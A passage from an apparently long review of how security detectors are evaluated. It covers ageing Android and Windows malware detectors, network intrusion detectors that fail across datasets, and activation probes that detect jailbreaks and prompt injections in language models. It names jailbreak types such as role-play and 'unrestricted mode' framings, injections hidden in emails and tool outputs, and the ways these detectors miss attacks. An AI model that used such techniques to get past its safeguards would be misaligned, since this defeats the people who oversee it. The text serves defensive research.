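The last of these drops is hard to interpret because LAMDA does not follow the third rule. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps, but they found only 794 malicious apps for 2024 and 23 for 2025, against 44,640 harmless apps in 2025. A detector that flagged 1.3% of those harmless apps would raise about 580 false alarms, so its F1 would be only 7% even if it caught all 23 malicious apps. The detection rate does not depend on the number of harmless apps, but a rate based on 23 malicious apps is imprecise, and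 2025 still counts as one of eight years in the average.

Incorrect labels may partly explain the 2017 drop. Haque and colleagues compared each malicious app's original number of antivirus detections with a more recent count. The number had fallen by more than half for 24% of the malware from 2017 and 19% from 2018, compared with less than 10% in every other year. Some of these apps may have been harmless all along, in which case the detector was right not to flag them.

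Haque and colleagues doubt that labels are the main cause. They repeated the experiment ten times, each time using only malware flagged by exactly the same number of products, from four to thirteen. The loss was severe every time. With malware that exactly ten products had flagged, LightGBM's F1 fell from 0.86 to 0.20 in the 2016–2017 test and to 0.16 after that.

The test is not fully realistic because Haque and colleagues chose the detectors' 4,561 features using apps from all years, which no developer could have done in 2014. This is a form of data snooping, and its effect on the scores is hard to predict.

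### Do detectors age as fast outside Android?

The few comparable results for Windows show smaller losses. Kan and colleagues trained a detector on three months of files from EMBER, a predecessor of EMBER2024, and the detector's AUT over the next 21 months was 0.80. Its F1 dropped in January 2018 and then stabilised, but the drop is partly due to the dataset, because EMBER's creators deliberately put malware that was harder to detect into the 2018 files. In *AsmRAG* (2026), the F1 of a detector that uses EMBER's features fell from 0.948 in mid-2023 to 0.905 in the second half of 2024.

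For malicious PDF documents, Kan and colleagues measured an AUT of 0.97. They suggest that Windows and the PDF format change more slowly than Android. However, the PDF test lasted only ten weeks, and the test portion of EMBER2024 covers only twelve. In EMBER, a file also counted as malware only if at least 40 antivirus products flagged it, which probably selects malware that is easy to recognise.

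Ageing also affects detectors that do not examine files. Some malware uses an algorithm to generate domain names to find its operators' servers. *DRIFT* (2026) tested three detectors of such names on data up to 2025, and all three missed far more of the names as the gap between training and test years widened.

### Two datasets that follow the rules and disagree

Even for Android, two recent papers report different results for the same detector, CL-Malware, on apps from 2017 to 2021. In *Moirae* (2026), the detector's accuracy fell from 92.5% in 2017 to 61.5% in 2021. In *MARD* (2026), its F1 stayed around 90% until 2019, and its accuracy in 2021 was 71.4%.

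In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) investigated a disagreement of this kind between two widely used datasets, APIGraph and Transcendent (the one Kan and colleagues used). Both datasets follow the three rules and cover 2014 to 2018, yet all five detectors they tried scored consistently higher on APIGraph. When they trained Drebin on one year and tested it on the next, its AUT averaged 0.88 on APIGraph and 0.72 on Transcendent. HCC, a neural network that also learns from family labels, averaged 0.91 and 0.72.

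In the Transcendent dataset, new malware families steadily replaced the ones from the training year, while the APIGraph dataset showed no clear trend. Chow and colleagues identified five choices that can cause such differences, none of which the three rules cover.

#### What counts as an app's date

The first two rules depend on dates, but an Android app has several. Transcendent uses the creation date stored in the app's code. Attackers can alter this date, and Android's development tools have removed it by default since 2016. The date also puts old malware in the wrong period when someone republishes it years later.

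Chow and colleagues rebuilt the Transcendent dataset twice, once by following its original procedure in May 2025 and once using only the apps that AndroZoo held when the original was made. The May 2025 version contained more malware from already known families in its 2017 and 2018 data. Following the same procedure later therefore produces a different, and probably easier, test for the same years.

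APIGraph uses the date VirusTotal first received each app. Chow and colleagues compared such dates with the upload dates of 430,000 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023. The sets of apps that the two kinds of date placed in the same month had a yearly average similarity of only 0.13 to 0.23, where 1 means identical. Allowing for a delay between the two dates did not raise the similarity much. The researchers recommend using the date an app reached its store.

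#### A lucky choice of period

Researchers usually pick one training period and one test period. The table shows how much the result on Transcendent depends on that choice. Each column gives the AUT after training on one year and testing on the next.

| Detector | 2014→2015 | 2015→2016 | 2016→2017 | 2017→2018 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
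| DeepDrebin | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| MalScan | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| RAMDA | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.11 |

Someone who tested only on 2018 would choose MalScan, which had the lowest score of the four in both 2015 and 2016. Chow and colleagues call this temporal luck. They propose moving the training and test windows forward through the whole dataset, calculating the AUT each time, and reporting the mean and standard deviation, as in the last two columns.

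Four windows are much better than a single split, but they are still few. Drebin's lead over DeepDrebin is 0.02, and it comes almost entirely from 2017. The table is enough to separate Drebin from MalScan in most years, but it is not enough to tell whether Drebin or DeepDrebin is better.

#### Which stores the apps come from

Arp and colleagues had already shown that Drebin can learn to tell app stores apart. Chow and colleagues confirmed this in an experiment that did not order apps by time. They trained Drebin on harmless apps from Google Play and malware from other stores, and 10% of the test apps were malware. Its F1 was 0.899 on new apps with the same origins but 0.082 when they swapped the origins, which is lower than the 0.18 it would have scored by flagging every app.

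Even when Drebin's training malware and harmless apps all came from Google Play, it scored 0.776 on other Google Play apps but 0.265 on apps from other stores. Chow and colleagues recommend drawing malware and harmless apps from the same store, and reporting results for each store separately if a test covers several.

#### How many antivirus products must agree

APIGraph counts an app as malware if at least 15 products flag it, and Transcendent if at least four do. Both discard apps with fewer flags, so a high threshold leaves out malware that many products miss. In AndroZoo, even a threshold of four excludes 56% of the apps that at least one product has flagged.

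When Chow and colleagues rebuilt APIGraph with a threshold of two, HCC's AUT fell from 0.84 to 0.77 overall and from 0.84 to 0.68 over the last 18 months. Changing the threshold made no significant difference on Transcendent. Chow and colleagues recommend a threshold of two because it better represents the whole population of malware. However, it may also label more harmless apps as malware when two products flag them by mistake, so part of the drop could reflect worse labels rather than harder malware.

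In these experiments, HCC's AUT on APIGraph was still 0.83 with Transcendent's threshold of four, so the threshold can explain little of the gap between the two datasets. The apps' sources are a more likely cause. In APIGraph, nearly all the harmless apps are from Google Play and 82% of the malware is from VirusShare, whereas about half of Transcendent's malware is also on Google Play. Chow and colleagues did not calculate how much each choice contributes, and they stress that changing one affects the others.

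#### How many apps are enough

Neither dataset's creators explained its size. A statistical method calculates how large a random sample must be to represent general properties of apps, such as file size. It produced a sample with 206 malicious apps among 26,947 when applied to Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023, which is far too few. Drebin's average AUT on such samples was 0.09.

Chow and colleagues therefore calculated the sample size separately for malware and harmless apps. This gave 19,645 malicious apps and 26,946 harmless ones, on which Drebin scored 0.59. When they made the mix more realistic by increasing the harmless apps to nine times the malware, Drebin's score fell to 0.43. HCC did best of the five detectors on this version, with 0.46.

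Chow and colleagues drew three samples in this way and released the first as the Hypercube dataset. It contains 196,450 apps, all from Google Play, ordered by upload date and labeled using a threshold of two. They acknowledge that their method can under-represent rare families and that the 10% share of malware, an estimate from 2019, may be out of date. In AURORA, a study of detectors' confidence, F1 also declines steadily on Hypercube.

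### How many datasets meet these standards?

Chow and colleagues also reviewed 527 papers on Android malware and found 42 datasets. Forty of them (95%) did not follow at least three of the five recommendations. For 33, the creators ignored the type of date when choosing apps, and more than half of the datasets mixed sources. Only seven were tested with more than one choice of training and test period. Seventeen were large enough, but none came with an explanation of its size.

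Only two datasets, Transcendent and the original TESSERACT collection, met at least three recommendations, and some of the survey's authors helped create both. Most of the other datasets predate the recommendations. The 95% figure is therefore a poor measure of how careful researchers have been, but it does mean published scores from different datasets are rarely comparable.

### What a time-ordered score can establish

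If the dates are right, a time-ordered score estimates how a detector would have performed if someone had deployed it on a given day and never updated it. Such a score is enough to refute a claim that Android malware detection is nearly solved. It is also a fairer basis for choosing between detectors than a score from a random split, if the ranking holds over several periods.

A drop in score does not show what caused it. The 2017 results on LAMDA could reflect new malware, changes in harmless apps, unstable labels or a change in what AndroZoo collected. A high score can be just as ambiguous, because testing on later data does not reveal shortcuts that persist from year to year, as Tegegn and Rubin's mixed-source data suggested.

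Past losses also do not give developers a rate they can apply to the next year. LAMDA's detectors did better on apps from 2019 to 2022 than on those from 2017 and 2018, although their training data were older by then. A developer who extended the trend up to 2018 would have overestimated the loss in the following years, and one who extended the trend up to 2022 would have missed the next drop in performance.

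The first rule is also becoming harder to check. Moirae's developers report that their system, which uses AI agents and was not trained on the test collection, kept an accuracy of 87% to 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021. If the model behind such a system was trained on text written after 2021, that text may have included analyses of the malware families in the test. The results would then show that the system can recognise malware from those years today, but not that it would have caught the same malware when it was new.

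## How much detection is lost on data from another source?

A detector's training data can differ from the inputs it receives in use in source as well as in age. A company that buys a network detector runs it on its own network, where the computers, programs and users differ from those the developer recorded. In the app-store experiments, Drebin did far worse on apps from stores that were missing from its training data.

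### How the tests work

In a cross-dataset test, researchers give two datasets the same features and labels. The labels are usually "attack" and "harmless", because two datasets rarely contain the same types of attack. The researchers train a detector on part of dataset A and score it on the rest of A, which is the ordinary test. They then score the same detector on dataset B without retraining it. The difference between the two scores is the estimated loss. Finally, they swap the datasets and repeat the test, because a detector can transfer well in one direction and badly in the other.

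With three or more datasets, researchers can use leave-one-dataset-out testing. For datasets A, B and C, they train a detector on B and C and test it on A, then repeat with B and then C held out. Each detector learns from several sources, so the peculiarities of any one source should matter less.

Holding out one type of attack shows whether a detector recognises an unfamiliar type, but not how well it works on data from another source. Suppose researchers collect jailbreaks (prompts that get a language model to break its safety rules) from a few websites, remove every jailbreak that uses role-play from the training data, and test the detector on those. The training data still include other prompts from the same websites.

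| Test | Source in the training data? | Attack type in the training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | Yes | Yes |
| Hold out one attack type | Yes | No |
| Leave one dataset out | No | Usually |
| Leave out every dataset of one attack type | No | No |

### From one network to another

Many intrusion datasets consist of flows, which are summaries of single connections between two computers, including details such as the connection's duration and the number of packets and bytes sent each way. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) uses two related collections of flows, CIC-IDS2017 and CIC-IDS2018. The two collections share features, attack types and most of their attack tools, but their test networks differ.

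With a random split of the 2017 data, a random forest had an F1 of 0.997. The table shows what happened when Campos trained on one collection and tested on the other. (The false-positive rates follow from the detection rates and balanced accuracies that Campos reports.)

| Training → test | Algorithm | Attacks caught | Harmless flows flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 → 2018 | Random forest | 68.3% | 11% | 0.776 |
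| 2017 → 2018 | AdaBoost | 36.7% | 7% | 0.517 |
| 2017 → 2018 | XGBoost | 23.5% | 0.1% | 0.381 |
| 2018 → 2017 | Random forest | 40.1% | 8% | 0.459 |
| 2018 → 2017 | AdaBoost | 63.3% | 32% | 0.430 |
| 2018 → 2017 | XGBoost | 29.5% | 21% | 0.274 |

F1 is not a reliable way to tell which direction is harder, because it rises with the share of attacks in the data. Attacks make up about 58% of the 2018 data as Campos prepared them and about 20% of the 2017 data.

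The fall from 0.997 also overstates how much detection is lost when the network changes. One attack campaign can produce thousands of nearly identical flows, and a random split puts some of them in both the training and test sets. Campos therefore ran a stricter test within each dataset, holding out whole campaigns (approximated by day where the data did not identify them). The best F1 on the 2017 data was then only 0.596, even though the training and test flows came from the same network.

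On the 2018 data, a random forest trained on the other 2018 campaigns caught 68.6% of attacks and flagged 14% of harmless flows. One trained on the 2017 data did about as well, at 68.3% and 11%. For this algorithm, most of the apparent loss therefore came from the change of campaign, and the change of network added little. XGBoost lost more when the network changed. On the 2017 data, it caught 47.4% of attacks after training on other campaigns from the same network, but only 29.5% after training on the 2018 data, with many more false alarms. The comparison is imperfect because some held-out campaigns used tools that appeared nowhere else in their own dataset.

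Errors in the data also explain part of the loss. Other researchers published a corrected version of the 2017 collection, with repaired labels and a better division of traffic into flows. With whole campaigns held out, XGBoost's best F1 was 0.949 on this version and 0.596 on the original. Campos kept only successful attacks in the corrected data, which may have made detection easier. The transfer tests used the original collections, so some of the "missed attacks" in the table may be labelling mistakes.

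*Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (Hossain, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared two less similar collections. UNSW-NB15 records an ordinary computer network, and TON_IoT records internet-connected devices. A random forest trained and scored on the same collection had an accuracy of 95.1% on UNSW-NB15 and 99.8% on TON_IoT. Accuracy fell to 38.1% when it was trained on UNSW-NB15 and scored on TON_IoT, and to 39.5% in the other direction.

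These results are worse than guessing. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that the detector trained on UNSW-NB15 flagged 38% of the attacks in TON_IoT and about 62% of the harmless records. The patterns it had learned to associate with attacks were more common in TON_IoT's harmless traffic than in its attacks.

When logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, was trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on TON_IoT, it flagged 99.8% of the attacks but also practically all of the harmless records. Its accuracy of 77.8% and F1 of 0.875 look much better only because about 78% of the TON_IoT records are attacks, so a program that flagged everything would have scored about the same.

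### Is the loss due to having few features in common?

Hossain and colleagues used each dataset's full set of features in the ordinary tests but only seven in the transfer tests, because the two datasets shared no others. They acknowledge that the missing features may explain part of the fall. They did not run an ordinary test with the same seven features, which would have shown how large that part is.

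Other studies trained and tested detectors on datasets with the same features. Layeghy and Portmann (2022), in *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, used versions of four datasets, including UNSW-NB15 and TON_IoT, that share 43 features in NetFlow, a standard format for flow records. A random forest's F1 was 92% within UNSW-NB15 and 77% within TON_IoT, but 0.25% or less when it was trained on one and tested on the other, in either direction. Some other algorithms seemed to transfer from UNSW-NB15 to TON_IoT, but the best F1 was 81%, compared with 78% for flagging every flow in that version of TON_IoT.

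Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, found that removing features can even help. They trained XGBoost on the NetFlow version of UNSW-NB15 and tested it on that of CIC-IDS2018, with equal numbers of attacks and harmless flows. They suspected that some features identified the recording equipment instead of the attack. One suspect was a packet's time-to-live, a counter whose starting value depends on the sender's operating system. They removed the suspects in three steps:

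| Features removed | Features left | F1 on the same network | F1 on the other network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-live | 36 | 0.997 | 0.049 |
| Packet lengths as well | 32 | 0.997 | 0.028 |
| Three TCP connection features as well | 29 | 0.997 | 0.812 |

Missing columns cannot explain the F1 of 0.049, because both tests used the same 36 features. The ordinary score also did not show which version would transfer. The 0.812 probably overestimates performance on a third network, because Atif and Ali chose the 29 features using scores on the second. Even with those features, the detector flagged 27% of the harmless flows, and its F1 was 0.073 when it was trained on the second network and tested on the first.

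Atif and Ali suggest that the detector learned to look for high volume because many of the attacks in CIC-IDS2018 flood a target with traffic. It would then miss the quieter attacks in UNSW-NB15. Atif and Ali did not measure detection by attack type, which would have tested this explanation.

In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) reached a similar result with only 16 features. They trained four small detectors on traffic from industrial devices. Every detector had an F1 of about 0.97 on other traffic from the same dataset. F1 fell to between 0.18 and 0.28 on a second dataset, Gotham, and to between 0.09 and 0.13 on a third, WUSTL-IIoT-2021. The objection still partly applies to WUSTL-IIoT-2021, which has no data for four of the features, but Gotham has all 16.

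The share of attacks affected which of the two datasets looked harder. All four detectors scored lower on WUSTL-IIoT-2021 when attacks kept their natural share, but lower on Gotham in the samples that Hakim and colleagues describe as balanced. Their figures imply that attacks made up about 37% of the "balanced" WUSTL-IIoT-2021 sample but still only about 10% of the Gotham one, which would explain the reversal. The detectors behaved much the same on the natural and "balanced" samples. For example, the decision tree caught 97.6% of the attacks in both WUSTL-IIoT-2021 samples, while also flagging about 99% of the harmless traffic.

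A shortage of common features may add to the loss of detection, but detectors fail on other networks even when the datasets have enough features in common. A feature can have the same name and units in two datasets but be related to attacks in only one.

### Windows malware from other collections

Several public collections of Windows programs use the features of EMBER, which makes cross-dataset tests easier. Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection*, trained on EMBER's 2018 files and on BODMAS, a collection from 2019 and 2020. They then tested on four other collections. These are the results for LightGBM with 384 features, the version that did best on held-out files from the training collections:

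| Test files | F1 | AUC | Detection rate at 1% false positives | Detection rate at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out EMBER and BODMAS | 98.3% | 0.998 | 97.5% | 91.3% |
| TRITIUM: threats found in 2022 | 98.2% | 0.998 | 96.3% | 81.1% |
| INFERNO: malware made with security testers' tools | 92.3% | 0.977 | 86.5% | 81.9% |
| SOREL-20M: a large collection no newer than the training files | 83.5% | 0.949 | 35.5% | 14.8% |
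| ERMDS: deliberately disguised programs from 2022 | 83.7% | 0.550 | 9.4% | 3.0% |

Age does not explain this pattern. TRITIUM is newer than all the training data and SOREL-20M is not, yet the detector did almost as well on TRITIUM as on its own test files and far worse on SOREL-20M. A time-ordered test on files from a single source would not have shown this loss.

The last two columns show the loss most clearly. SOREL-20M's AUC of 0.949 looks respectable, yet at 1% false positives the detector missed nearly two-thirds of the malware. Even these rates are generous, because they assume a new threshold for each collection, which a company could set only with labelled files of its own. (The 0.1% column is also imprecise for INFERNO, which has only 1,432 harmless files, so that 0.1% is one or two of them.)

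In the ERMDS row, the F1 is a decent 83.7%, but the AUC is close to the 0.5 of random guessing. The paper lists 30,229 malicious and 76,662 harmless files in ERMDS, but with those counts, an F1 of 83.7% would require an AUC of at least 0.72. The two counts are probably swapped. If so, flagging every file as malicious would give an F1 of 83.5%, which means the detector had learned almost nothing that worked on disguised programs.

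Adding training data from another source did not reliably help. When Vieira and colleagues added ERMDS to the training data, LightGBM's AUC rose slightly on INFERNO, from 0.977 to 0.984, but fell on SOREL-20M, from 0.949 to 0.654. Its detection rate on SOREL-20M at 1% false positives fell from 35.5% to 6.0%. They attribute the drop to a mismatch between ERMDS and the other collections.

### Eighteen collections of prompts

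*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applied leave-one-dataset-out testing to detectors of malicious prompts. These prompts include jailbreaks, plain requests for harmful content, attempts to extract secrets, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in an email or web page that a language model will read. Fomin used 18 public datasets containing a total of 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious.

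The detectors are linear probes. When a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. For Llama-3.1-8B, the main model in the study, the list has 4,096 entries. A linear probe multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Training on the labelled prompts changes the probe's weights but not the language model.

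Fomin first tested the Llama-3.1-8B probe with five-fold cross-validation, in which prompts from every dataset appear in both training and testing. Its AUC was 0.996. He then merged a very small dataset with a near-copy of it, which left 17 datasets, and tested the probe on each one after training it on the other 16. Pooling the scores from all 17 tests gave an AUC of 0.912. A random harmless prompt therefore outscored a random malicious one 8.8% of the time, up from 0.4%.

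| Language model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC with the dataset left out | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

(The rounded AUCs for the smallest model differ by 16.9 points.) The cross-validation scores are nearly identical, so no one could have predicted from them that the Qwen probes would lose about twice as much as the others. Fomin chose which layer of each model to use by leave-one-dataset-out accuracy, so the scores in that column are, if anything, slightly too high.

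The combined AUC can fall even when every probe ranks its own prompts well, because a different probe scores each dataset and one may give generally higher scores than another. This cannot fully explain the low combined AUC, because the AUC within a single left-out dataset was sometimes poor too. It was 0.994 for the safeguard dataset but 0.655 for BIPIA, which hides instructions in emails, code and tables.

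Six datasets come with official test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy on each with and without the rest of the dataset in training:

| Dataset | Accuracy with the source in training | Accuracy with the source left out |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

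The two columns use different samples of prompts, so small differences mean little. The results also depend on the language model. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, a set of instructions hidden in the output of software tools, without having trained on it. The probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of it.

### Naming the dataset

Eleven of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless. A probe that could identify which dataset a prompt came from could therefore label every prompt in those eleven correctly. To test whether datasets can be identified this way, Fomin trained a separate classifier to name each prompt's dataset. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among 18 datasets.

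The classifier shows that the information is available, but not that the malicious-prompt detectors use it. For five datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts, the average gap in accuracy was still 12.5 points, so the loss is not confined to one-sided datasets.

To look for shortcuts, Fomin needed features that people can interpret, which single activations usually are not. He used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activations as 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active at a time. Ideally, each stands for one concept, such as role-play or email formatting. He trained a probe on these features and calculated a measure called retention for each one:

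retention of feature j = the lowest value of (weight of j with one dataset removed) / (weight of j with all datasets)

Suppose two features both have a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, and there are three datasets. Fomin's procedure would retrain the probe three times, with one dataset missing each time:

| | Full weight | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.8/2.0 = 0.9 |
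| Feature 2 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.2/2.0 = 0.1 |

Feature 1 counts as evidence of an attack whichever dataset is left out. Nearly all of feature 2's weight comes from dataset B. If its weight became negative without B, the ratio would also be negative, which would mean that the feature indicated "harmless" in the other datasets.

Fomin treated a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) met this definition on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) on Gemma-3-27B. On Llama-3.1-8B, changing the cut-off to 0.3 lowers the share to 14%, and changing it to 0.7 raises it to 56%.

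However, a feature can have low retention without being a shortcut. If only one dataset contains attacks hidden in the output of software tools, a feature that correctly recognises such attacks will lose its weight when that dataset is removed. Weights can also move between features that carry the same information. Retention measures how much a feature depends on a dataset, so someone still has to examine the feature to judge whether that dependence is a fault.

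### Removing the suspects did not close the gap

Removing these 14 features did not raise the score on left-out datasets, as it should have if they caused the loss. The average AUC over the mixed datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin explains this by saying that other features carry the same information and replace the removed ones, and he explicitly does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. The experiment doesn't rule out shortcuts either, since it removed only 14 of 131,072 features.

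He also tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Gemma-3-27B:

| Remedy | Change in leave-one-dataset-out score, in points |
|---|---|
| Train against a second classifier that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give prompts from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| Do the same, but less strongly | −0.5 |
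| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Remove 22 suspected shortcut features (Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

None came close to closing gaps of 8 points or more. Fomin did not tune the methods exhaustively, so better settings may exist.

The most informative failure was removing the 16 directions. Removing 16 random directions changed the score by only 0.02 points on average, so the 16 that identify the dataset must also carry information about attacks. Removing them raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail, a collection of malicious emails, but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. The result suggests that developers cannot remove information about the source without losing information about attacks, at least with this method.

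### New tricks from familiar sources

Tests that hold out only a type of attack can give much better results. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) trained BERT, a small language model, five times to detect jailbreaks, each time leaving a different type out of training. The AUC was at least 0.99 every time. The detector caught 96% of role-play jailbreaks without having trained on any. The lowest rate of the five was 92%, for jailbreaks that make an ethical appeal.

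These jailbreaks were of a new type, but they did not come from a new source. Of the 1,483 jailbreaks in the study, 1,405 came from one collection, which also supplied 13,735 ordinary prompts. Three of the five types were closely related, such as telling the model that it is in an unrestricted mode and telling it that it is a superior version of itself. Classifiers with an accuracy of a little over 80% assigned most of the type labels, so some examples of the held-out type probably stayed in the training data under another label.

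Fomin's experiments allow a more direct comparison, because he also held out every dataset of the same kind at once. For jailbreaks, the detection rate was 70.8% with one dataset left out and 69.8% with all of them left out, so training on other jailbreaks hardly helped the probe when the source was new. For plain harmful requests, training on similar data mattered a lot, and the rate fell from 71.1% to 44.6% without it. A high score on an unseen type is therefore little evidence of how a detector will do on an unseen source, and the reverse can also be true.

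Detection rates can differ widely even between datasets of the same type. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench when each was left out of training.

### When the test is too harsh or too lenient

Leave-one-dataset-out testing treats each dataset as a stand-in for a setting where someone might use the detector. The test is too harsh if the dataset is unlike any such setting. In mosscap, for example, every prompt tries to extract a password from a chatbot told to guard it. A poor score on mosscap matters little to a company whose chatbot guards no passwords, and a company whose chatbot does guard them could add similar prompts to the training data.

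Differences in how datasets label attacks can also look like failures of detection in this test. The deepset collection labels prompts about political bias as attacks, so a detector trained elsewhere on a narrower definition would be marked wrong for classifying them as harmless.

The test is too lenient when the datasets resemble each other more than they resemble real use. Fomin merged two datasets that used the same password instructions, because otherwise the probe could have trained on one and been tested on nearly the same prompts in the other. He also found that 10.5% of the prompts, all harmless, were exact copies of prompts in another dataset, and he expects that removing them would widen the gap. Network datasets can have the same problem. One research group published both UNSW-NB15 and TON_IoT, although the two come from very different test networks. Even well-chosen public datasets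 don't show how a detector will perform against attackers who adapt to it.

Fomin recommends choosing datasets that differ in attack types and formatting, and checking them with the classifier that predicts which dataset a sample came from. If the classifier often confuses two datasets, they are probably too similar to count as separate sources, and testers should leave both out together.

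## Which attacks and which users does a good average score conceal?

Suppose a company's network produces a million events a day, and 100 of them are part of attacks. A detector with a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. For at least half of the alarms to be real, it could flag at most 95 of the 999,900 harmless events, a false-positive rate of about 0.01%. Security teams therefore need very strict thresholds, and at those thresholds a detector can do much worse than its average score suggests.

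Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument for intrusion detectors. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of ignoring how rare something is when judging a test for it. Axelsson imagined a site with a few dozen computers that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. The share of intrusive records is then 20 in a million, or 0.00002. If d is the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are real:

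precision = 0.00002d / (0.00002d + 0.99998f)

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 67% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Missing 30% of the intrusions lowers precision by about 8 points, whereas flagging a hundred times as many harmless records makes almost every alarm false. Axelsson expected operators to ignore the alarms when so many are false, even if they had time to investigate them all. He compares this to burglar alarms, which are easiest to get past in the daytime, when staff are used to false alarms. He assumes two intrusions a day, and more frequent attacks would make the requirement less strict.

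### How developers set a threshold

Developers first choose a false-positive budget, such as 1% or 5%. They then run the detector on a sample of harmless inputs, called calibration data, and set the threshold so that only that share scores above it. With 200 harmless prompts and a budget of 5%, the threshold falls just below the tenth-highest score. This calculation uses no attacks. The detection rate is the share of attacks that score above the resulting threshold.

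Two detectors with the same AUC can catch very different shares of attacks at the same false-positive budget. A detector that scores every attack above 94% of harmless prompts and below the other 6% has an AUC of 0.94. With a budget of 5% it catches no attacks, because the threshold lies above all of them, but with a budget slightly over 6% it catches them all. A detector that scores 94% of attacks above every harmless prompt and the rest below all of them also has an AUC of 0.94, but it catches 94% of attacks with either budget.

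The AUC does set a lower limit. At a false-positive rate of f, the detection rate must be at least

(AUC − (1 − f)) / f

or zero if this is negative. (To the left of f, the curve can't rise above the detection rate at f, and to the right it can't rise above 1, which limits the total area.) An AUC of 0.95 or less therefore guarantees no detection at all at 5% false positives, and an AUC of 0.99 or less guarantees none at 1%. Even the EMBER2024 detector's AUC of 0.9949 guarantees a detection rate of only 49% at 1% false positives. The measured rate was 94.48%, so the limit can be far too pessimistic, but nobody could have known that from the AUC.

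### From curated prompts to real users

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested what happens to a threshold when the harmless prompts change. They used four detectors that look for jailbreaks in a language model's internal signals. MTK compares a prompt's internal representation with those of stored examples. GradSafe compares gradients, which describe how training on a prompt would change the model. HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the model's internal states. The fourth is a linear probe like the ones Fomin trained. The baseline was windowed perplexity, which measures how improbable each stretch of a prompt is according to a language model.

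They ran all five on four open language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each combination, they set a threshold with a 5% budget on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied it to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which real users had typed into a chatbot:

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
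| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could push the rate up to about 9%, but 16 of the 20 results are higher. On WildChat, a second collection of real users' prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded the budget. Tehabsim and colleagues removed WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak to check whether a few disguised ones among the "harmless" prompts were responsible, but this changed little. The small calibration sample was not the cause either, because MTK flagged fewer real users when they calibrated it on equally few ToxicChat prompts than it did with the Dolly threshold.

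Part of the explanation for MTK and the linear probe is that 300 of their 800 harmless reference examples also come from Dolly. The calibration prompts were different but came from a source the detectors already treated as harmless, so they scored low and produced a low threshold. This is another way shared origins can make a detector look better than it is.

A low threshold also inflates the detection rate. With the Dolly threshold, MTK on Llama-2 caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across twelve jailbreak families. After recalibration on ToxicChat, it flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts from real users and caught 57.0% of the attacks. On Llama-3, recalibration lowered the detection rate from 93.3% to 74.2%.

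### A family that scores high and goes undetected

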